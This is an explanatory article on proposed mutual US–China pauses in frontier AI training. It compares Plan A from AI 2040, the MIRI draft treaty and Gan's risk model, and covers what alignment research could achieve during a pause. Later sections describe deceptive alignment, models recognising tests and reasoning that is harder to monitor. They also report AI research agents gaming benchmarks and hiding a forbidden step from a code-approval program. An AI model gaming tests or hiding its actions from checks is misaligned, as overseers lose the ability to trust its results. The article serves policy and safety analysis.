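# Mutual pauses in frontier AI training between rival states, and the time they could buy to study alignment

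## What a mutual pause is and why anyone proposes one

A mutual pause in frontier AI training is an agreement between rival states to stop, for a limited time, training AI systems more capable than any that already exist. In practice the rivals are the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. Proponents want time to research how to ensure that an AI system that outperforms its makers does what they intend. Nobody knows how hard that problem is, and much of the case for a pause rests on the hope that researchers would find out if they had some years to work without a race.

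The reasons for the proposal come from machine learning, but it would work mostly like arms control, in which hostile governments agree to limits and then check on each other.

### Training, compute and alignment

Current AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, consist of a very large set of numbers and a program that applies them to an input. Training sets those numbers. First, the system repeatedly predicts text or other data, and the training program slightly adjusts the numbers after each error. Later, in reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Frontier training is either kind of training when it aims to produce a system more capable than any existing one. Running a finished system to answer questions or write code is called inference and is separate from training.

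All of this uses compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two rival AI programmes and divides a developer's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so a developer that halts frontier training has hardware to spare. Gan chose the model's inputs to illustrate a scenario and did not measure them, so its results are limited as evidence.

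Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment difficulty is the amount of research, time and lost performance it would take to align systems more capable than people. This difficulty is unknown because those systems do not exist yet, and evidence from weaker ones may not carry over. The blogger Scott Alexander gives several reasons for doubt in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay on one of the current proposals. Stronger systems will act more independently, scheme better and meet options unlike anything in their training, and they may draw stranger lessons from that training. If so, a method that works tolerably now could gradually fail.

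Others find the present evidence more encouraging. In a 2023 debate that Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose argued that developers' success in getting language models to behave suggests that alignment is going fairly well. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes replied that the same success could produce deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well towards people who have power over it while having other goals. The debate left this unresolved because both hypotheses predict a well-behaved model, so observing more well-behaved models does little to show which is right. Researchers would need tests for which the two hypotheses predict different results, and designing those takes time.

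### Four policies that share a word

In a *unilateral pause*, one state halts frontier training while its rivals continue. The pausing state can keep this up only while it stays ahead. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so the leader can pause for at most that long.

In a *mutual pause*, both countries stop frontier AI training, and the gap between their systems stays the same. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month mutual pause is only slightly safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone. The chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses and does safety research meanwhile, and 27 percent if both do. But if the rival also stops, the pause can last longer than 12 months, and at 24 months the chance falls to 7 percent. That figure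 depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to reach AI better than human experts in every field thereby ends the danger from the other country's programme as well. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 79 percent with a 24-month mutual pause, compared with 99 percent in a race.

A *mutual slowdown* lets both sides keep training under a shared limit on pace. Much of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that this non-profit research group published in July 2026, works this way: as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two countries raise a common ceiling on capability at the same time and by the same amount. The difference from a pause is more than one of degree. Gan writes the danger at any moment as

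$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\,\right] e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the capability of the best system, $\dot{F}$ is the speed at which capability grows, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a system of that capability in use at all. The second is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A halt sets the second term to zero for as long as it lasts. A slowdown spreads it over more months, during which safety knowledge can grow and reduce it, but the first term then runs for more months too.

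A *permanent ban* would stop frontier training for good, but hardly anyone in this literature explicitly calls for one. The closest proposals are open-ended prohibitions with a condition for lifting them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, is a draft treaty that would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) until developers can build it safely. If that condition is never met, the prohibition is, at least formally, a permanent ban. Most participants in the 2023 debate doubted that any stop could last forever, because chips and training methods keep improving and a government cannot police every computer.

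People often confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue that Alexander published in March 2026, a supporter suggests that America open talks with China on an agreement both sides could enforce. The opponent answers, "We can't unilaterally pause AI! China would destroy us!" The supporter explains that the proposal is bilateral and then tries to guess the real worry. China might refuse, or sign and cheat. The world might lose the benefits of AI, or the economy might suffer if chatbots shut down (they would keep running, since only the training of new systems would slow). The opponent answers each guess by repeating that China would race ahead while America sat still.

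The piece is partisan and gives the opposing side no good arguments. Still, Alexander supports his complaint with statements calling for an international arrangement from the campaign group PauseAI, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, and from David Krueger, who spoke at pause protests. His claim that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause seems right about the activists, but it is less certain for everyone who thinks about AI strategy. One option in the 2023 debate was for the leading laboratory to use its lead for safety work, alone if necessary, which is a limited form of unilateral restraint. The objection about China does apply to that option, and its advocates accept this by tying the length of the pause to the size of the lead.

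### The argument and what each step needs

The reasoning behind a mutual pause is that if both states stop frontier training, researchers can gather evidence on how hard alignment is without either state falling behind the other. The two governments would then use that evidence either to make a further agreement or to restart training under rules they have reason to think are safe.

For the first step, each government must be able to tell whether the other has stopped, and must have time to respond if it hasn't. In Gan's model, an agreement can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a breakout (a secret resumption of training) costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country does better by stopping if it expects the other to race, so they still have to negotiate an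 agreement to stop.

The agreement must survive for as long as the research takes. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing during the pause, which makes a breakout faster every month.

The argument depends most on the third step. Safety research has to continue while frontier training stops, and existing systems have to be good enough to learn from. The first condition matters a great deal in Gan's simulations. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and gives all the freed compute to customers, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 80 to 71 percent. If it moves that compute into safety research instead, the chance falls to 29 percent. But the simulations can't show whether real research would reduce the risk this much, because the model assumes how quickly research improves safety, which is what a pause is supposed to investigate. Gan fitted that rate to a judgement by the AI Futures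 Project that a strict regime of safety assessments would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent.

Belrose objected in 2023 that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Alexander replied that the handful of alignment researchers he had asked still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The objection is weaker if the pause begins later, because researchers would have better models to study, but training would also stop closer to whatever level is dangerous.

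Some supporters would do without the third step. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, told Astral Codex Ten that she and others want a long pause in which alignment research might succeed, or in which people at least stay alive if alignment turns out to be impossible. This position is coherent and does not depend on the research succeeding, but it gives up the natural end point and so becomes more like the open-ended prohibition.

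The final step requires both governments to interpret the evidence in roughly the same way, which is more likely if they agree beforehand on what would count. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue suggests red lines that would trigger a pause and "green lines", methods of control that both sides would have to see before winding it down. Belrose instead expected a culture war over when to lift the pause, with little connection to the state of safety research. Matthew Barnett, another participant in 2023, pointed out that supposedly temporary moratoria have become permanent before, as with above-ground nuclear tests. Clear good news would support a restart and clear bad news an extension, but the evidence may be ambiguous, and the chain does not specify what to do if each side can interpret it as it likes.

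### From an open letter to a proposal between governments

The idea reached a wide public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) noted that they did not explain how verification would work. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted the *AI Pause Debate* (2023), whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was. Astral Codex Ten sorted their views into five groups: a pause of fixed length, a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause until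 regulators are ready, a total stop, and no pause at all. The organisers found nobody to defend the letter's six-month pause, partly because most people expected the companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. A mutual pause already had advocates, including Bensinger (2023), who endorsed a pause through a multilateral agreement in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*. David Manheim, to whom he was replying, was surprised by how misleading the terms had been and thought that many opponents were objecting to something the supporters had not proposed.

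When the idea returned, its proponents addressed governments and wrote out terms. The draft treaty of November 2025 had full text and commentary, and its proponents admitted that it would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. The earlier ambiguity between a pause and a slowdown also returned. Semafor described the scenario as a call for a temporary pause of frontier research, while Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized it as advice to "slow everything down". Both descriptions are fair, since the scenario contains a pause within a longer slowdown.

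Much of this debate uses the AI Futures Project's lettered scheme for sorting strategies, which Marsh outlines in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Plan A is a verified international agreement to slow development, chiefly between the United States and China. In Plan B, the American government builds a lead of at least a year without such an agreement and uses it for alignment research. In Plan C, a leading company tries something similar with little government help. Plan D is a race between companies. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) assigns roughly ten years to Plan A, one to three years to Plan B, and two to nine months to Plan C. A mutual pause falls under Plan A, which Marsh considers much the best of the four and also the least likely.

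## What would stop and what would continue

A government that agreed to a pause would have to tell its companies which work to stop and which could continue. Two proposals are detailed enough to show what that order might contain. One is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. From here on, "Plan A" refers to this scenario, not the wider category in the lettered scheme. The other is the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

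Plan A and the MIRI draft would both put the United States and China in charge and leave existing chatbots running. They differ over how capable AI should become before training stops. Under Plan A, companies would keep building stronger systems at a controlled pace until the systems match the best human experts. The MIRI draft would forbid training runs of a size that companies had already completed dozens of times by mid-2025.

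### Plan A: a ceiling that rises and then stops

In the scenario, the two governments reach their deal in 2029, when AI companies are close to automating their own research. The governments want to avoid an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one and progress becomes too fast for anyone to supervise.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026), an unofficial digest that quotes the scenario at length, the deal in Plan A begins with both countries declaring their data centres and the whole world temporarily halting new training runs while the governments negotiate lasting rules. Data centres can still serve customers during the halt, because the likely way to enforce it is to check that they run only finished models. This halt is the part of Plan A closest to what most people mean by a pause.

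Training then resumes, with the main push in the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten. The same companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others) train new systems in monitored data centres, below a common ceiling that the two governments raise together, and people everywhere can use the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, described the accompanying rules to Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Companies would publish almost everything about their training, including their alignment methods, so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and other companies could catch up. They would keep customer conversations private and the weights, the numbers set during training, secret. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and a covert project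 could use them to start its own intelligence explosion.

Under Plan A, the ceiling rises mainly because companies get more chips. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the deal pauses software progress from about 2030, while total compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033. Data centre construction therefore continues on a huge scale.

In the scenario, the limit on AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", which Kokotajlo describes as like human experts but cheaper and faster. Nobody may train anything stronger, but almost everything else expands. The number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live on a dividend from the new wealth. The economy could grow so fast that countries agree to limit it to one doubling a year, using tradable allowances for compute.

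The choice of this level rests on two judgements. The first is that people could still contain such systems. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the model does. Nobody in the project expects this to work against superintelligence, which is why the plan stops short of it. The second judgement is that weaker systems would not help enough. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers working alone would probably fail to solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion honest AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed could plausibly do it in a few years. This assumes the AI researchers are honest, but the work of making them trustworthy is part of what the pause is for.

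Superintelligence follows in 2040, although the date is less firm than the title suggests. Alexander says the scenario restarts so soon for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if aligned AI advisers ask them to. Kokotajlo likewise allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. However, the project rejects an agreement that relies from the start on lasting for generations. The START treaties on nuclear arms fell apart after about thirty years, and the project favors resuming under good conditions over resuming in the middle of a collapse.

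### The MIRI draft: limits below the existing frontier

Plan A limits what an AI system can do, while the MIRI draft limits the compute used to train one. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to regulate capability directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it. Compute is a poor substitute for capability, but inspectors can measure it. The difficulty of predicting capability is also a problem for Plan A, which needs a reliable way to tell when a system in training is about to exceed the plan's limit.

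The draft regulates training runs by size. Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, it sets no restrictions. Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, developers must submit their code, their data and an estimate of the compute before they begin, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. These runs may use only techniques from an approved list. Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, the draft prohibits training.

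That last limit is below what developers have already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed $10^{24}$ by then. A treaty could not recall them, because many developers had published the weights. People could keep using these models, but once the treaty took effect, companies could not build new ones on the same scale. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a cap below what the parties already have, since it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

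If the agreement capped only new models, a company could get around it by improving its strongest existing model with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, and prohibits it above $10^{23}$ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. This still allows small adjustments, such as adapting an old model to a company's documents, but should prevent large gains in ability.

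These rules would do little if states could hide their chips, so each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and house it in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

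The number 16 follows from the limits on training. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s running at realistic efficiency need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to perform $10^{24}$. An unregistered cluster could therefore do some training without permission, but training a prohibited new model would take impractically long. Breaking the limit on post-training existing models would take much less time. At the same speed, 16 chips would reach that limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP in about ten weeks, so someone with a published model and half a million dollars of hardware could break the rule without owning anything the treaty requires them to register.

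The most unusual part of the draft restricts research. States would have to control or prohibit work on training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. For prohibited topics, the ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope the burden would be narrow, because they estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and because researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis or materials science.

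The draft treaty does not prohibit alignment research as such, and its technical body could exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training. Researchers could mostly study existing models without trouble. But much alignment research consists of training models differently to see whether they behave better, and a method that makes a model more reliable may well make it more useful and capable too. Officials would have to decide case by case whether such a method was safety work or restricted research. If they were strict, they would block some alignment experiments, even though the pause is meant to give alignment researchers time.

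| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2029 in the scenario | As soon as governments will agree, possibly in stages |
| What stops | All new training runs for a time; from the mid-2030s, training beyond the level of top human experts | New models above $10^{24}$ FLOP; further training of old models above $10^{23}$ FLOP |
| Training that continues | Runs below a shared, rising ceiling | Runs up to $10^{24}$ FLOP, with approval needed from $10^{22}$ |
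| Research on better AI methods | Companies publish it; the deal slows progress in software | States prohibit or control it for general-purpose AI |
| Safety research | The main purpose of the pause, with AI systems doing most of the work | Permitted, but may overlap with restricted research |
| Use of existing models | Continues | Continues on monitored chips |
| Chips and data centres | Very large expansion | Production continues under monitoring, and the parties may cap it |
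| Length | Until 2040, or longer if alignment is unsolved | No fixed end; potentially decades |

Existing models would stay in use under both proposals, but on new terms. Under the MIRI draft, monitors might slow the connections between chips, because training (at least with the methods of 2025) needs much faster links than serving customers does. If monitors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Plan A would keep far more AI in use but would limit how much of it could run without records. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the scenario, cites a worldwide cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that reliably keep no data about their users. Anything above the cap would have weaker privacy guarantees or none. This would be a serious drawback if most business and politics came to depend on AI, as the scenario assumes.

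### Why the MIRI draft stops sooner

The two groups agree that a race is likely to end badly, but they disagree about whether expert-level AI would be more useful or more dangerous during a pause.

Scher and colleagues would stop before such systems exist because compliance is easier to check while the models in circulation are fairly weak. A treaty can then concentrate on training, which takes thousands of chips in one place. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well. The same applies to a model that can do AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Checking what a model is working on is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. Delay also gives more countries time to acquire chips and build secret facilities.

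Scher and colleagues would not rely on AI systems to solve alignment. Early systems may be too weak to solve it quickly, and stronger ones may be misaligned themselves. In that case, people would have to get honest work from systems whose goals conflicted with it. They accept that a very careful version of the plan might succeed, but they think the stakes are too high to depend on it. They think even five years might not be enough to solve alignment, and they instead want an agreement that could last for decades.

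The AI Futures Project treats this as a reasonable disagreement. Its own options include a complete stop, called Plan S, and passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040* explain when that would be better than Plan A and when it would be worse. Plan S is better if the deal would be stable and more capable systems would either not help much with safety or be too dangerous to use. Plan A is better if the deal would be fragile and the systems would be helpful and safe. The project is uncertain but leans towards Plan A, because it thinks even a well-run full stop could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. After ten years without expert AI, both countries might then be racing again with alignment still unsolved.

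The fragility of a deal is a reason to want results quickly, but it is also a reason not to hold the parties as close to superintelligence as Plan A would. Plan A needs a working agreement during the period when each side has millions of expert-level AI systems and far more chips than before. If the deal collapsed then, whoever wanted to race could start from a much better position than under the MIRI draft. By the scenario's estimate, only two months would separate top-expert-dominating AI from superintelligence on the default path.

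MIRI's proposal may be adopted too late to work as written. Its focus on training rests on an August 2025 judgement that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a treaty signed in 2029 would need strict controls on the use of models from the first day. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could deteriorate if they waited.

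### Why a cap on FLOP loosens

A limit on training compute is fixed, but what developers can achieve within it is not. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. The MIRI draft uses an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues from 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes $C_0$ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one will take

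$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^{t}}$$

after $t$ years. A cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would then allow, one year on, a model as capable as one that takes $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP now, which is what DeepSeek-V3 needed. After four years it would allow the equivalent of $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 80 times the original limit, without anybody having broken a rule.

The limit on unregistered chips has the same problem. To keep an equally capable model out of reach, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster size to a third every year. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. Soon after that, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

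Progress can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with reducing the training compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A similar discovery during a pause could suddenly make the cap far too high. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have also improved results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which a limit on training does not measure.

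Algorithmic progress might be slower than threefold a year during a pause. That estimate describes a period when companies ran ever larger experiments, which researchers may need to find and confirm improvements. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a cap on large runs would also slow the progress that makes the cap less effective. The cap would not protect against a clever idea that works on small machines, which is what the MIRI researchers worry about most.

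The MIRI proposal would restrict the research itself and ban sharing prohibited work. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it does almost the opposite by making companies publish what they find. Another participant in the same discussion thought this was a fatal flaw, because somebody would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and no rule about data centres could then help. A Plan A co-author replied that limits on communication between researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if there were political will and the drawbacks were manageable. Secrecy would also be a problem between governments, according to a further reply. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and both learned of such an algorithm, each government could run it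 in secret, and the pause would depend on both being too frightened to try.

A third approach restricts the supply of chips but not work on algorithms. A commenter who calls this "Plan A*" guessed that heavy limits on compute could buy 15 to 30 years in many cases, even while research continued. One advantage over Plan A is that neither side would have a vast stock of new hardware if the agreement collapsed. But it would mean giving up most of the economic growth that Plan A offers in return for restraint.

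### Who decides about new cases

A treaty can't list in advance every technique that researchers might invent. In the scenario *AI 2040*, for example, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, in which a model goes on learning while it works. The commercial value would be enormous, but regulators have been approving models based on tests before release, and those tests mean little if a model can gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

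The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly an agreement at all. States sign treaties to settle disputes by rules rather than threats, and a government would hesitate to join a deal with no rules for settling the central question of what is forbidden. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better procedure, and still thought open research with case-by-case bargaining was better than the present situation. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign. Case-by-case bargaining also leaves the length and strictness of the pause unsettled, because each new technique reopens the negotiation.

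Under the MIRI draft, a technical body led by a director-general proposes changes to the FLOP limits, the size of registered clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research. In an emergency the director-general can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Either government could therefore block a reduction in the cap as well as a rise. Since a fixed cap permits more capable models every year, a government that wanted a looser agreement could get one by blocking reductions.

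## What researchers could learn about alignment during a pause

During a pause, researchers can test the models that already exist, examine their weights and activations, and adjust them with small amounts of further training, but they cannot study the next generation. How much a year of this work would reveal about the difficulty of alignment depends on which questions researchers can answer by studying existing models.

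Some failures are easy to see. If a chatbot agrees with whatever its user believes, researchers can count how often it does so on a thousand test questions, change the training and count again. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo doubts that this cycle is enough, because deceptive alignment could hide a whole class of errors until it was too late to correct them. Passing a test is therefore much weaker evidence that a method works than failing is that it doesn't.

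| Question | Can existing models answer it? | Result that suggests easier alignment | Result that suggests harder alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a repair for a known failure hold in new situations? | Yes | It holds, including on larger models | It weakens with size or only hides the failure |
| Can auditors find a bad goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model? | Yes | They find it without hints | The model passes the audit and later acts on the goal |
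| Can a weak supervisor get honest work from a stronger system? | Partly, by pairing weak and strong models | Honesty survives a wide gap in ability | Honesty falls as the gap widens |
| Does a model behave the same in tests and in real use? | Partly | Behaviour stays the same as tests become more realistic | Behaviour gets worse |
| Do the methods work on new designs and on systems more capable than people? | No | Only stronger systems can show this | Only stronger systems can show this |

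Alignment would look easy if most results fell in the third column and the methods had few drawbacks. It would look hard if the methods worked but needed constant repair, or made the systems much slower or weaker. Intractability would be harder to establish, because no experiment can prove that a solution doesn't exist. The strongest evidence would be several unrelated methods all failing, and failing worst on the most capable existing models. That would be a reason to extend the pause, though a critic could always reply that nobody had yet thought of the right approach.

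The last row of the table is one reason Kokotajlo expects more than one stop. He thinks AI may go through several design changes on the way to superintelligence, each with many training runs, and that developers will sometimes have to halt, reassess and restart a run. On this view, a single pause would answer the questions for only one generation of systems.

### Failures that researchers can already measure

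*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could repair ten visible alignment failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, power seeking, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. All ten had benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), so nobody had to judge by eye whether a repair had worked. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, and tried to repair much smaller models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

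Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before any result came in. It then trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

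$$c = \frac{\text{result after training} - \text{result before}}{\text{perfect result} - \text{result before}}$$

The program took the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test problems, and the rules forbade them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

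For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark hidden from the agents. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every failure in simulated conversations where an auditing program tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for one benchmark alone, however, the improvement did not generalise. Researchers who relied on narrow tests during a pause could therefore think alignment is easier than it is.

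Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours each. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85 percent of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because they could look at a score and try again, while each person submitted an idea without testing it, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find.

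Monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 records of their work, and may have missed other cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the program that approved their code.

This is limited good news about how hard alignment is. Once somebody has defined a failure and built several sound tests for it, reducing it in a small model seems to take a couple of days. At the quoted rate of about $4 per agent-hour, the agents' time costs around $1,000. The experiment provides much less evidence about failures that nobody has defined or that a system conceals. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title is narrower and more accurate.

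A more difficult problem is how to supervise a system when people can't check its work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this scalable oversight. Researchers can imitate this by having a weak model supervise the training of a strong one, which doesn't require a new frontier model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents too, and the agents again outperformed human researchers. But experimenters can score such work only because they know the right answers, and they wouldn't know them for a problem beyond human ability.

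Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for this reason. They cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous when humans judge their work badly and miss mistakes. If that is right, researchers would progress fastest during a pause on the questions whose answers are easiest to check, and governments could mistake this for progress on alignment as a whole.

### Models that recognise a test

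Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment if the model has recognised that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent over one training run.

One run doesn't establish a trend, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. But the finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes to establish alignment through good test results, because those results may become weaker evidence as models improve.

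A pause would at least keep the models from changing while researchers studied them. Researchers could compare saved versions from different stages of training, build tests that models find harder to distinguish from real use, and see whether the models behave differently. If behaviour got worse as the tests became more realistic, researchers would have to discount many earlier results. If it stayed the same, a high rate of models recognising tests would be less worrying.

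Many models also write out their reasoning, which a person or another program can read for signs of a bad plan. In September 2026, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. This suggests that alignment is getting harder, because developers are losing a check on their systems as those systems become able to do more damage.

If models' reasoning becomes harder to follow because the models are more capable, the reasoning of later models will probably be even harder to follow. If a choice in training is responsible, a developer could choose differently, though its model might perform worse. A company in a race has little reason to accept worse performance unless its rivals do too.

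### Research effort, safety taxes and elapsed time

A safety tax is the extra cost or lost performance that developers accept to use a safer method. Kokotajlo compares it to the price of seat belts and airbags. The tax may also be extra time, such as when a safer method needs a longer training run. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

One Plan A co-author concludes that the value of a slowdown depends less on its length than on how much useful safety research people and AI systems do in that time, and on how much developers can give up to make their systems safer (the "safety tax").

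This co-author guesses that solving alignment well enough might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. No agreement will last that long, but a large number of capable AIs might do the research in a few years. They would also have to study the right kind of system. If the world had paused AI development for a decade before the transformer was invented, researchers would probably have had to throw away most of what they learned about safety.

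Some efficient AI methods are hard to supervise. For example, future models may reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can read, instead of in text. Two countries that could verify each other's compliance could both ban neuralese and use more chips to reach the same capability without it.

The co-author personally estimates the chance of a great future at 95 percent with ten years of Plan A done well, 50 percent with a uniform ten-year slowdown, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The uniform slowdown would strictly limit compute, with no exception for safety research, because officials couldn't tell it apart from capability research. By these estimates, a uniform slowdown adds 30 points over no slowdown, and doing Plan A well instead adds a further 45.

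These estimates are one person's judgements, and the 95 percent figure assumes that events follow the scenario. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if Plan A happens, so the two figures are compatible only if the 95 percent also assumes that the plan is carried out well. Both slowdowns last ten years, so the estimates don't show how much of the benefit a shorter one would lose. The co-author thinks that five well-run years could reduce the risk more than ten badly run ones, but that is a separate judgement. By these estimates, a government that could get only the crude version would still more than double its chance of a good outcome.

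Getting useful research out of a pause is harder than stopping training, since a company knows better than its regulator which of its work is really about safety. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, tries to avoid the need for regulators to make that distinction. It would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research, starting at perhaps 5 percent and rising to 25, and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share to improve its models would have to share that research with its competitors, so it would have less reason to mislabel the work as safety research.

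The drawback is that companies would not want to publish the code behind their best models, so they might run the safety experiments on less relevant systems. The AI Futures Project is unsure how to balance openness with relevance and suggests that outside auditors approve exceptions. Even using a quarter of all compute for these experiments would teach researchers little if they studied the wrong systems.

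### What a month of research is worth in Gan's model

Gan's economic model puts numbers on the value of research time. Its hazard equation multiplies every danger by $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which keeps growing during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper about a single developer, explains how fast it grows:

$$\dot{S} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

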